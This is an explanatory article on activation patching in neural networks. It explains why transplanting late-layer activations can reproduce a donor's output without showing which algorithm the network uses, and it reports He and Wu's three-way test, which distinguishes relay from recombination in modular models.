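# Activation patching: when a transplant reproduces a network's outputs but not its algorithm

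## Activation patching and the claim that a network implements an algorithm

Activation patching is a technique for studying the inside of a neural network. The experimenter runs the network on one input, records some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and writes them over the corresponding activations while the network processes a second input. If the output changes, the overwritten activations mattered to it. The run that supplies the activations is the donor, and the run that receives them is the recipient. Many papers instead call the donor the "source" and the recipient the "target", "base" or "destination". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

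Patching is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers mostly use it to find which parts of a network an answer depends on. Some also use it to argue that the network reaches its answers by following the steps of a particular algorithm. This is a stronger claim, and good evidence for it is much harder to get.

### Inside a transformer

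Most of the experiments concern transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for running patching experiments without programming. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

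Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions: a position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step in simplified form, which leaves out normalisation and other details:

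r(ℓ+1, t) = r(ℓ, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

Here r(ℓ, t) is the residual stream's vector at layer ℓ and token position t. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and that every layer reads from and writes to. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector from a late layer can therefore hold several kinds of information at once, such as the identity of the word, facts about the sentence and perhaps the answer itself.

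After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Normalising the scores gives probabilities, and those at the final position determine the next token. These last steps are called the readout.

The logit lens applies the network's unembedding to an intermediate state to show which tokens that state is closest to. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The logit lens is an approximation, because later layers may overwrite what it shows.

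### One transplant, step by step

Lincroft and colleagues explain patching with two short prompts and three runs, or forward passes.

1. The network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and predicts "Paris". The experimenter saves the activations. This is the donor run.
2. The network processes "The Colosseum is in" and predicts "Rome". This run shows what the recipient does when nobody interferes.
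3. The network processes the Colosseum prompt again. At one chosen layer and token position, the experimenter replaces the residual-stream vector with the donor's vector from the same place. The network computes everything after that point in its ordinary way.

If the third run gives "Paris", the transplanted vector was enough to produce the donor's answer in the recipient's context. If it still gives "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts was probably elsewhere. One patch provides little evidence, so researchers repeat the test across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

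The change is usually a matter of degree. A common measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhao divides the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

patch score = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the donor run, −4 in the recipient run and +2 after the patch. The score is 6/8, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. The score is below 0 if the patch moves the logit difference away from the donor's value, and above 1 if it overshoots that value.

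Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch that merely damages the network will also move the difference towards "Paris", even though it brings in no information about Paris. This happens because the unpatched recipient has a much higher logit for "Rome" than for "Paris", and the damage lowers the "Rome" logit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

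The choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect. A donor prompt about the Louvre changes only the landmark in the Colosseum prompt, an Italian translation changes the language, and replacing "the city of" with "the country of" changes which fact the prompt asks for. Patching misses components that do the same thing in both runs. For example, if one prompt is about the country Angela Merkel leads and the other is about the country Joe Biden leads, patching finds the components that handle the two names but misses any that determine that the answer should be a country.

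Even with a well-chosen pair, patching a whole residual-stream vector is a coarse intervention. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, points out that such a swap may transfer semantic content, how far the computation has progressed and other contextual information together. A successful swap does not show which of these produced the effect.

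### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching works in two directions. The clean prompt is the one on which the network shows the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. In denoising, the experimenter copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and looks for those that restore the behaviour. Success means that the patched activations were sufficient to restore it. In noising, the experimenter copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run and looks for those that break the behaviour, which shows that the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Ablation is a cruder relative of noising that sets activations to zero or to an average value, so it needs no second prompt.

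Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that noising (corrupting a component) and denoising (restoring one) can identify different components. In the circuit, component C is the only one connected to the output, and it depends on components A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong. Noising therefore finds all three components, while denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of them, restoring either is enough, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works. Real networks have similar redundancy. When researchers disable an important attention head (one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer), another sometimes partly compensates, and noising then understates how much the disabled head normally contributes.

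Another of their invented circuits is more relevant to what we can infer from a restored output. It completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring its clean output brings back "Prize", even though the recipient's words are still random and its attention head has copied nothing useful. The neuron's clean output already contains the result of the earlier steps, so the recipient doesn't have to carry them out.

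### Information that is present but unused

A linear probe is a simpler tool than patching, and it leaves the network's activations unchanged. It is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property from those activations. For a bracket-matching task, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) pairs the activations at each step with the true nesting depth at that step, trains a probe on 80% of the pairs and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the property can be predicted from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

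Probes can mislead by picking up something superficial. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) finds that the length of a programming prompt alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt will pass. Probes can also recover information that doesn't affect the model's answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs an extreme case, a model that always chooses class zero even though its score for the other class reveals the correct label exactly. A probe of that model's final state therefore recovers the correct label even for the inputs the model gets wrong.

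Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found similar mismatches by using both probes and patches on a trained network. They had trained the network, a 12-layer vision transformer, to count between one and ten black shapes until it made no errors. A vision transformer treats small squares of an image as tokens. This one computes its final answer from an extra classification token that combines information from the rest of the image.

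In the final layers, a probe on a square containing an object recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but transplanting that square's activation from an image with a different count left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the object squares, yet moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse transplant changed it from 2 to 1. The count could also be read from the classification token by the middle layers, but transplanting that token's activation changed the answer only near the end of the network. Huang and Chang used one trained network and 20 pairs of images. Their preliminary explanation is that attention may have stopped carrying information from the object squares to the classification token by the last layers.

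A network may still use information even if patching it has no effect. *STAGE* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, on 100 examples in which the target was swapped for another. A probe could read the relevant information, but transplanting it did not, on average, bring the robot's action closer to the one the new target called for (the distance was 1.344 with the patch and 1.290 without it). *STAGE* interprets this as weak transfer and explicitly not as proof that the model doesn't use the information. Zhao gives general reasons for the same caution: a second circuit may do the same job, or the donor's value may not fit the recipient's context.

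### One function, many algorithms

Patching can show that an activation influences the output, which a probe cannot. The claim that a network implements an algorithm is stronger, because it means that the network computes its outputs through that algorithm's steps. For this claim to be true, the network must represent the algorithm's intermediate variables (the quantities computed between input and output) and use them as the algorithm does.

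In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), the neuroscientist David Marr, writing about brains, distinguished the nature of a computation from the algorithms that carry it out. He later used the example of a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* take from his book *Vision* (1982). The theory of addition specifies what the register computes, and its algorithm is to add the least significant digits first and carry. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models, whose algorithms emerge in training, so researchers have to infer them.

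Matching outputs cannot establish which algorithm a network implements. Suppose two programs add three numbers, a, b and c. One computes a + b and then adds c, while the other computes b + c and then adds a. They give the same output for every input, so comparing outputs cannot tell them apart.

A transplant can. Let the recipient's numbers be 1, 2 and 3, with a total of 6, and the donor's 4, 1 and 7, with a total of 12. Copying the donor's value of a + b, which is 5, into the first program makes it print 5 + 3 = 8. Copying the donor's value of b + c, which is 8, into the second makes it print 1 + 8 = 9. Each result differs from both totals, because the program has combined a transplanted intermediate variable with a number of its own, and each is the result that the program's particular algorithm predicts. If the experimenter copies the finished total instead, both programs print 12 and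 the difference between them disappears. (Causal abstraction, a theory of when a network counts as implementing an algorithm, builds on comparisons of this kind and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of transplants after which the network gives the output that the hypothesised algorithm predicts.)

The Eiffel Tower experiment has the same ambiguity. One network might work out "Paris" at the word "Tower" and send the city's name forward to the last position. Another might send the landmark's identity forward and look up the city at the last position. Both would complete the prompt correctly, and in both, patching the last position at a sufficiently late layer would change the output from "Rome" to "Paris".

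Some experiments control for the possibility that a transplant moves only an answer and not the computation that produced it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which stress-tests claims about the roles of attention heads, uses pairs of prompts that share an answer but require different computations. If transplants between them change the output as much as the transplants of interest do, the effect comes from the answer string and is not evidence that a computation has moved.

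He and Wu (2026) show in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* that the ambiguity arises in trained networks as well as in theory. They compared two models, each built from modules that exchange messages, which differed only in their training data. Accuracy, ablation and a standard patch gave the same result for both. Yet in one model the receiving module relayed an answer computed elsewhere, while in the other it worked out the answer by combining the message with information of its own. So when a recipient gives the donor's answer, that alone doesn't show whether the transplant carried over a computation or only its result.

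## Why a late transplant carries the donor's answer

A recipient can give the donor's answer simply because of the way layered networks work, whatever algorithm they run. One can cut such a network at any depth. Call the part before the cut h and the part after it g. The early part turns an input x into an internal state h(x), which in a transformer consists of the residual-stream vectors at all token positions. The late part turns that state into the output. The whole network f applies one part after the other:

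f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h for short

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) divides language models in this way to study how a prediction develops from layer to layer.

If an experimenter replaces the recipient's whole state with the donor's, the late part receives h(donor) and returns g(h(donor)), which is the donor's own output. The match is exact at every depth and for every pair of inputs, whether the early layers have finished the answer, done half the work or only turned the words into vectors. A complete transplant before the first layer is equivalent to running the network on the donor's prompt. The experiment can therefore expose a bug in the patching code but gives no information about the algorithm.

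### When only one position changes

Researchers usually replace the vector at a single position, often the last one, which determines the next token. The later layers then work on a mixture, because attention can still read the recipient's words at the other positions. Belrose and colleagues write the network's output as a function of the state at layer ℓ. In words, for one position:

logits = unembedding(normalise(state at layer ℓ + everything the later layers add))

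The transplant fixes the state at layer ℓ, but what later layers add to that state depends partly on the recipient's other positions. The output therefore matches the donor's only to the extent that these additions don't outweigh the transplanted vector's contribution to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, apart from the effect of normalisation, each addition to the residual stream also adds to the logit difference, so summing the contributions gives a reasonable approximation.

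Invented numbers can illustrate this for the Eiffel Tower donor and the Colosseum recipient. The donor's late vector puts "Paris" 6 logits ahead of "Rome". The remaining layers can still use information from "Colosseum" in the recipient's prompt, and they shift the balance towards "Rome" by 1.5 logits, so "Paris" still wins by 4.5. Normalisation rescales this lead but, small offsets aside, doesn't reverse it. For "Rome" to win, the remaining layers would have to shift the balance by more than 6 logits.

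At an earlier layer, the donor's vector might favour "Paris" by only 1 logit, and the many remaining layers might subtract 5, so the recipient would answer "Rome" by a margin of 4. After the last layer, the transplanted vector alone determines the next token, so the match is exact again. Late transplants therefore tend to succeed regardless of how the donor arrived at "Paris", because the donor's vector has had more layers in which to build up a lead and the recipient has fewer layers in which to undo it.

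### Two networks that add three digits

Two networks, one matching each addition program, return only the last digit of the sum, (a + b + c) mod 10. Network A computes a + b first, and network B computes b + c first. The donor's digits are 2, 3 and 4, so its answer is 9. The recipient's digits are 1, 5 and 1, so its answer is 7.

As with the programs, transplanting the finished sum makes both networks print the donor's answer, but transplanting the intermediate variable makes them print different answers. Network A receives the donor's 2 + 3 = 5, adds the recipient's last digit, 1, and prints 6. Network B receives the donor's 3 + 4 = 7, adds the recipient's first digit, 1, and prints 8.

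| Transplanted into the recipient | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | 7 |
| the donor's intermediate sum | 6 | 8 |
| the donor's final sum | 9 | 9 |

A late transplant can even work between the two networks. If A is the donor and B the recipient, replacing B's whole state with A's makes the output g_B(h_A(donor)). This equals A's answer as long as B's readout maps that state to the same output as A's readout would. B then prints 9 even though it never computes a + b, the step A used to get 9. The matching output is evidence of compatible readouts but not of a shared algorithm.

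Even closely related networks may not meet this condition. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base language model and a fine-tuned version of it. The two models have different final normalisation and output layers, and in one comparison, exchanging their late-layer states at every position transferred only part of the difference between them. For networks that developed separately, experimenters often fit a map from one network's states to the other's.

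### Relay and recombination

The last two rows of the table show two ways a recipient can use what it receives. In a relay, the recipient passes on an answer the donor already computed. In recombination, it combines a transplanted intermediate variable with its own information to compute a new answer, called the hybrid answer, which here is 6 for network A and 8 for network B.

He and Wu illustrate the distinction with the question "Where is the football?" In the recipient's world, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the donor's world, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. One module stores who holds what and sends a message to a second module, which stores where people are and outputs the answer. The experimenter replaces the message with the donor's. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer is still "room". If the message already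 contains the donor's answer and the module forwards it, the answer is "kitchen". If the message names Bill and the module looks up his location in its own memory, the answer is "hospital". The football is not in the hospital in either world, so the first two mechanisms would not produce that answer.

### What to expect at each depth

Suppose network A does its work at the last token position. It forms a + b there in its early layers, then fetches c and adds it. Transplanting the last position's vector at successive depths should produce three outputs in turn:

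- 7, before a + b has reached the last position, because the later layers compute everything from the recipient's digits.
- 6, once a + b is there but c is not, because the recipient supplies its own c.
- 9, once the sum is complete.

Network B should produce 7, then 8, then 9. The two networks differ only in the middle range, so a sweep can distinguish their algorithms only there.

A real network may not show this middle range. If one layer does the whole sum, or if a + b stays at another position, the output at the last position jumps straight from 7 to 9. The donor's answer can also appear before the donor has computed it. Suppose the last position has gathered a + b = 5 and c = 4 but hasn't yet added them. The transplant copies both numbers into the recipient, whose later layers add them to make 9 without using any of the recipient's own numbers. An output of 9 therefore shows that the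 transplanted vector contained enough information to determine the donor's answer, but not whether the donor had already computed it.

A transplant made too early may fail even though the donor's vector contains the relevant value. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested this in Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer language model, using prompts that each contained a passage of text. Mazaheri replaced the vectors at the last few tokens with those from a donor prompt whose passage was in a different language, then checked at a fixed later stage whether the donor's language was still readable. With a transplant at layer 33, no trace of it remained. With a transplant at layer 36, about half of the effect survived, and survival levelled off from layer 39.

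Mazaheri's preferred explanation is that later layers restored the original language by rereading the recipient's passage, which was still in the prompt. Overwriting, or a poor fit between the transplanted vectors and their new surroundings, would cause the same loss. Hiding the passage after the transplant would help decide between them, but Mazaheri didn't run that test. Mazaheri attributes the effect of transplants at the deepest layers to wholesale copying of the donor's late computation.

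### When the answer becomes readable

Researchers can estimate when an answer is ready without transplanting anything. The logit lens does so with a simple formula:

logit lens(state) = unembedding(normalise(state))

The lens uses the formula for the full output, but with the later layers' contributions set to zero. In the Eiffel Tower example, it would show the transplanted vector's lead of 6 logits, while the network's output would show a lead of 4.5 logits.

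The logit lens works best near the output. As *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains, earlier layers often represent information in coordinates that don't match the unembedding's. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for several families of models. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model they tested, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the most recent input word. A blank or nonsensical lens reading therefore doesn't mean the answer is absent.

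Their tuned lens adds a small correction for each layer:

tuned lens(state) = logit lens(A × state + b)

The vector b stands in for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues keep the network fixed and train A and b to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the network's final ones. Because the lens is trained to match the network's output, not the correct answer, training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the network doesn't use. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted text much better than the logit lens did. But the fitted matrix may perform a little of the later layers' computation itself. If a simple linear relation connects landmarks to their cities, the tuned lens could show "Paris" some layers before the network has produced it.

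Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) compared the tuned lens with actual transplants in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* The donor prompt asked the model Pythia-6.9B whether a text was positive or negative, and the recipient prompt was a multiple-choice question with options A to D. They transplanted the vector at the position where the model generates its answer. After an early transplant, the model still chose one of the four letters. After a late one, it answered "positive" or "negative", neither of which answers the recipient's question. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options above all other words. Because the experiment counted either word as a success, it shows that the transplant carried over the donor's set of options, but not necessarily the donor's particular answer.

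Which layers count as "late" for a transplant depends on the word the model is about to produce. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it closer to layer 20. A transplant at layer 15 could therefore carry a finished answer when the next word is "the" and an unfinished one when it is a noun.

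Lens readings are also a weak guide to how strongly a state influences the output. At layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B, Mazaheri transplanted three different components and read the results with a related lens, which approximates the effect of the later layers by an average linear map. The three transplants shifted the readout towards the donor's language by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Transplanting the whole residual stream produced the predicted new answer in 29 of 80 pairs where the model had not chosen it before, while transplanting only the attention output did so in one.

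### Donors that share an answer

If only the finished answer matters, the experimenter can swap one donor for another with the same answer and get the same result. For example, a second donor could have the digits 6, 1 and 2, which also sum to 9, and a late transplant from either donor makes both networks print 9. The late state of a run that copied a 9 from its prompt without doing any addition would also make them print 9, provided the network represented the digit in the same way.

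The choice of donor does matter when the intermediate variable is transplanted. With the second donor, a + b is 7 instead of 5, so network A outputs 8 instead of 6. In network B, b + c is 3 instead of 7, so the output is 4 instead of 8. The same-answer control compares such donors and relies on this contrast.

The donor can have the same answer as the recipient. The digits 4, 0 and 3, for example, sum to 7, so a late transplant from that donor leaves the recipient's answer unchanged. Transplanting the intermediate variable instead makes network A print 5 and network B print 4, both wrong. A transferred answer cannot explain these errors, but general damage to the network might, so the experimenter has to check that the output is the specific wrong digit the algorithm predicts.

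*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses the opposite control, in which the donor prompt follows the same rule with different tokens. If attention heads from this donor still restore the behaviour, they must carry something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The study also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit, to check that the effect is specific to the circuit's heads.

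A third approach is to vary one input at a time. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied small transformers whose inputs include three variables, N, B and D. The experimenters replaced the information that the output positions read from one of the tokens for D with a donor's. The model's behaviour followed the donor when the donor had a different D, but not when it had a different N or B. If this route had carried the finished answer, donors with a different N or B should have changed the output too.

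The donors that differed from the recipient only in D could not have settled this. When the experimenters patched only layer 1 of their 10-layer models, the models gave the donor's answer in about 68% of cases and the recipient's in 25%. But because these donors had the same N and B as the recipient, the models would also give the donor's answer if they combined the donor's D with the recipient's N and B.

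### What the usual score leaves out

Many ordinary patching experiments have the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work, because small differences narrow down what each component is responding to. But when donor and recipient differ in only one respect, the hybrid answer is often the donor's answer. If the recipient's digits are 1, 5 and 4, its last digit is the same as the donor's, so transplanting a + b into network A gives 5 + 4 = 9, as a relay would. For the same reason, a standard patch could not distinguish He and Wu's two models.

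The common score, the fraction of the logit difference that a patch restores, is 1 in both cases. Using inputs with a distinct hybrid answer doesn't solve the problem if the experimenter records only this score. In a simplified version of the earlier example, with the recipient 1, 5 and 1, each network gives its chosen digit a logit of 10 and every other digit 0. The score uses the logit of 9, the donor's answer, minus the logit of 7, the recipient's. This difference is +10 in the donor run and −10 in the recipient run.

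A relay produces +10 and scores 1. Recombination in network A gives the digit 6 a logit of 10, but the score includes only the logits of 9 and 7. Both are 0, so their difference is 0 and the score is (0 + 10) / 20 = 0.5. Network B prints 8 and also scores 0.5, as does a network so damaged by the patch that it gives every digit the same logit. An experimenter who sees only the score might conclude that the patch had half restored the donor's answer, even though networks A and B were both working and had computed answers other than 9 or 7.

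The remedy is to choose inputs for which the recipient's, donor's and hybrid answers all differ, and then record which answer the network gives. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly advise using prompts that vary every variable in the proposed circuit when confirming a hypothesis. He and Wu selected cases using only the facts in the inputs, so the model's behaviour could not influence which cases counted. They also calibrated the test on networks built to relay or to recombine.

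### What a late transplant can locate

A late effect still shows where information is available. Suppose that, across many pairs of prompts, transplanting the last position's vector at layer 20 changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris", and the same transplant at layer 10 has no effect. By layer 20, that position contains enough information to determine the city, and the remaining layers don't restore "Rome" from the landmark still present in the prompt. This counts against any account in which information about the landmark first reaches the last position after layer 20.

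The failure at layer 10 is weaker evidence. The information may not have arrived yet, or later layers may have replaced it, as possibly happened in Mazaheri's early transplants. The success at layer 20 doesn't show where the network looked up the city. To find out, the experimenter has to transplant earlier states, or states at other positions, from a donor for which the competing accounts predict different answers.

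## Tests on networks whose computation is known

Researchers can find out whether a patching test gives the right result only by trying it on networks whose computation they already know. They can build such a network from an algorithm. Tracr, for example, compiles short programs into transformers. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a network that learned its task. They instead train networks to follow a chosen algorithm. During training, they make the same transplants in the network and in the algorithm, and penalise the network when its output differs from the algorithm's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that the tasks remain relatively simple because people design the circuits by hand.

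In a preprint dated November 2026, He and Wu mostly let training determine the algorithm. They then independently establish which part of the network computes the answer, for example by changing the facts that one part can read and checking whether the answer changes too. Their models have a shared message channel because the study concerns global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when specialised processes all receive it and can use it.

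### Split memories and a single channel

AFGW, their main design, is a language model with 6.9 million parameters. It reads short facts about who holds which object and where each person is, and answers questions about them. Two of its four modules can read these facts. The holder module reads only who holds what, and the location module reads only where people are. The model encodes every fact separately, so the two kinds don't mix before the modules read them.

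The modules run for four rounds to produce each word of the answer. In each round, the two fact-reading modules look something up, and all four modules update their states and write a message of 640 numbers. The channel blends the messages using learned weights, and every module receives the blend in the next round. When the question is "Where is the football?", the location module has to produce the answer. The output layer reads that module's state and lookups, the question and the words produced so far, but it has no connection to the channel. Information about who has the football can therefore reach the location module only through the messages it receives. Training supplies only the correct final answers, so the model has to learn what to send and how to use it.

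The transplant replaces the holder module's third message, the last one that any module reads, with the message from the donor run. The location module keeps its own memory, so in the football example each of the three possible answers corresponds to a different combination of facts:

| Who has the football | Where people are | Answer | What the location module did with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
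| recipient's facts (Jeff) | recipient's facts | room | ignored it |
| donor's facts (Bill) | donor's facts | kitchen | relayed an answer |
| donor's facts (Bill) | recipient's facts | hospital | combined it with its own memory |

This is the three-way transplant test, and it uses only cases in which all three answers differ. When the question instead names a place and asks for the object there, the two modules swap roles. Earlier experiments on pretrained language models used similar designs. For example, *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) combines a donor's request with a recipient's text in its retrieval experiments.

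### Why accuracy and a cut channel are not enough

He and Wu trained four main models, two on each of two datasets, and tested each on 512 three-way cases. Without any intervention, the models answered 2,006 of the 2,048 questions correctly. Cutting the channel, so that every module received zeros from it, reduced this to 488. The cut hardly affected questions that need only one memory, such as where a person is (2,027 correct before and 2,011 after), so it didn't simply break the models.

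The models depended on the channel more than the architecture required. An ideal guesser that saw only the question and the answering module's memory would get 46–53% of the two-memory questions right. With the channel cut, the models got 21–27%.

But these results don't show what the messages contain. Cutting the channel lowers accuracy whether the holder module sends "Bill", the name the location module needs to look up, or "hospital", the finished answer. The holder module can't read locations, but it could still produce "hospital" because the location module also writes to the channel. In principle, the location module could send its whole list of locations in an early round and let the holder module look up the answer.

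### Calibration on networks built to relay or recombine

He and Wu built two small reference designs to check that the three-way test can detect both mechanisms. In the relay design, the answering module sends an encoded table of its own facts to the sending module. The part that produces the answer then receives only a 32-number message back, so the sending module must compute the answer. In the recombination design, the sending module passes on information about the intermediate person, and the answering module uses it to look up that person in its own memory. He and Wu trained two networks of each design from scratch, supervising only the final answers.

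All four networks answered every question correctly. With the channel cut, the relay networks answered 27 and 62 of 1,024 questions correctly, and the recombination networks answered 269 and 262. The transplant changed every output in all four networks. An experimenter who measured only accuracy, dependence on the channel and whether a transplant had an effect would draw the same conclusion about both designs.

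The three-way test separated the relay networks from the recombination networks without error. Both relay networks gave the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases, and both recombination networks gave the hybrid answer in all 1,024. These are the easiest possible cases for the test, because the architecture forces each network to use one mechanism throughout. The results show that the test can detect relays, but they provide little evidence about how it performs on networks that mix mechanisms.

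### Two models that differ only in their training data

A harder comparison uses two models with the same architecture, starting point and order of training examples. In both, the sending module can read both memories, so it could find the whole answer by itself. For one model, He and Wu randomly replaced the facts of the answer type in the answering module's memory on every two-memory training example, but kept the correct answer as the target. This made that memory useless for the task, so only the sending module could compute the answer. The other model trained on intact facts. He and Wu tested both models with intact facts.

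On the main set of 512 held-out cases, the first model answered 511 correctly and the second answered all 512. Both failed on most questions when He and Wu cut the channel. In the three-way test, the first model gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the second gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

He and Wu then ran a standard patch and the three-way test on 512 further cases, using the same models and the same place in the network. For the standard patch, they chose donors that differed from the recipient only in who held what. In the football example, such a donor would give Bill the ball and put him in the hospital, where he also is in the recipient's memory, so the donor's answer and the hybrid answer would both be "hospital".

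| Cases out of 512 | Model trained with unreliable facts | Model trained with intact facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without intervention | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the channel cut | 90 | 119 |
| Standard patch: donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Three-way test: donor's answer | 512 | 0 |
| Three-way test: hybrid answer | 0 | 512 |

The standard patch had a perfect success rate in both models, and running more cases wouldn't have helped to tell them apart.

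Independent evidence supports the three-way verdicts. He and Wu changed a fact in one module's memory, left the messages alone, and checked which answer the model gave. They did this in 1,171 trials where the change implied a different answer. The relaying model's answers followed the sending module's copy of the facts in 1,168 trials and the answering module's copy in none. The other model's answers followed the answering module's copy in all 1,171 trials and the sending module's copy in none.

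Much less corruption than this also produced relaying. Four further models were trained with unreliable facts in only a quarter of the two-memory examples. Depending on the model and the set of cases, they gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Two also gave the hybrid answer in 17 to 44 cases, which suggests that they sometimes used the other mechanism. A standard patch would not have revealed this, because it moved all four models to the donor's answer in at least 473 cases.

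Relaying did not appear just because it was possible. When the sending module could read both memories and all facts were intact, four models matched to the main ones gave the hybrid answer in 1,991 of 2,048 cases. He and Wu also ran a blind comparison on sixteen less accurate models. They hid the models' identities and classified each model twice, once with the three-way test and once by changing the facts in its memories. The classifications agreed for all sixteen, but every model recombined, so the comparison shows only that the test avoids false reports of relaying. The evidence that it detects relaying comes from the reference networks and the models trained with unreliable facts.

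### What the main models do with a message

In the four main models, a single transplanted message produced the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases, or 97.2%. Of the other 58 outputs, 20 were the donor's answer, 15 were the recipient's and 23 were something else. Without the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer by mistake in 9 cases, or 0.4%. In a second set of 2,048 cases, built from new facts, the transplant produced the hybrid answer 1,969 times.

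The count of donor answers could miss copying when the model gets the donor's question wrong. If the model answers "garden" when the correct answer is "kitchen", a relay would forward "garden", but the count would include only "kitchen". He and Wu therefore also compared each output with the model's actual output in the donor run. They limited this check to the 1,994 cases where the transplant changed the output and the donor's actual output differed from both the recipient's original output and the hybrid answer. The main models copied the donor's output in 12 of these cases and gave the hybrid answer in 1,969.

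This correction matters more for weaker models. An earlier group of four, with less training, answered only 65–79% of the two-memory questions correctly. By the same measure, they copied the donor in 99 of 1,257 cases and gave the hybrid answer in 1,050. Their overall rate of hybrid answers was 61–73%. He and Wu also gave each model the hybrid facts directly, with no transplant, and the outputs matched those from the transplant in 90–96% of cases, including cases where both were wrong. Most of the missing hybrid answers were therefore mistakes that the models would have made on those facts anyway, rather than signs that they used only part of the message.

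Most of the message holds word vectors that the sending module fetched from its memory, and the rest holds control information. Transplanting only the word vectors produced the hybrid answer in 1,741 cases, while transplanting only the control information produced it in 41. This fits the idea that the message delivers something close to a name.

### Restoring and installing the memory queries

He and Wu intervened on the answering module's queries to find out how the module uses the message. A query is a vector that the module compares with the stored facts to select which to read. The message influences the next query but also enters the module's state directly, so it could affect the output by either route.

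The restoration test keeps the donor's message in place but restores the queries the module used in the untouched recipient run. If the message works by changing what the module looks up, the recipient's original answer should return. It did in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The installation test keeps the recipient's own message and inserts only the queries that the transplant had caused. This reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Both tests succeeded in 2,013 of the 2,015 cases where the transplant had changed the output.

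Neither test would be enough alone. Suppose an output depends on the product of the message b and the query q, each of which is 0 in the untouched run and 1 after the transplant:

output = b × q

The transplant changes the output from 0 to 1. Restoring q to 0 brings the output back to 0, so the changed query is necessary for the effect. But installing q = 1 while b is still 0 leaves the output at 0, so the changed query is not sufficient.

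In the football example, the changed query makes the location module read Bill's record instead of Jeff's. On average, the final lookup's weight on the record needed for the hybrid answer rose from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. Random query changes of the same size as the restoration left 93–97% of the transplant's effect in place, so disturbing the lookup was not enough to undo it.

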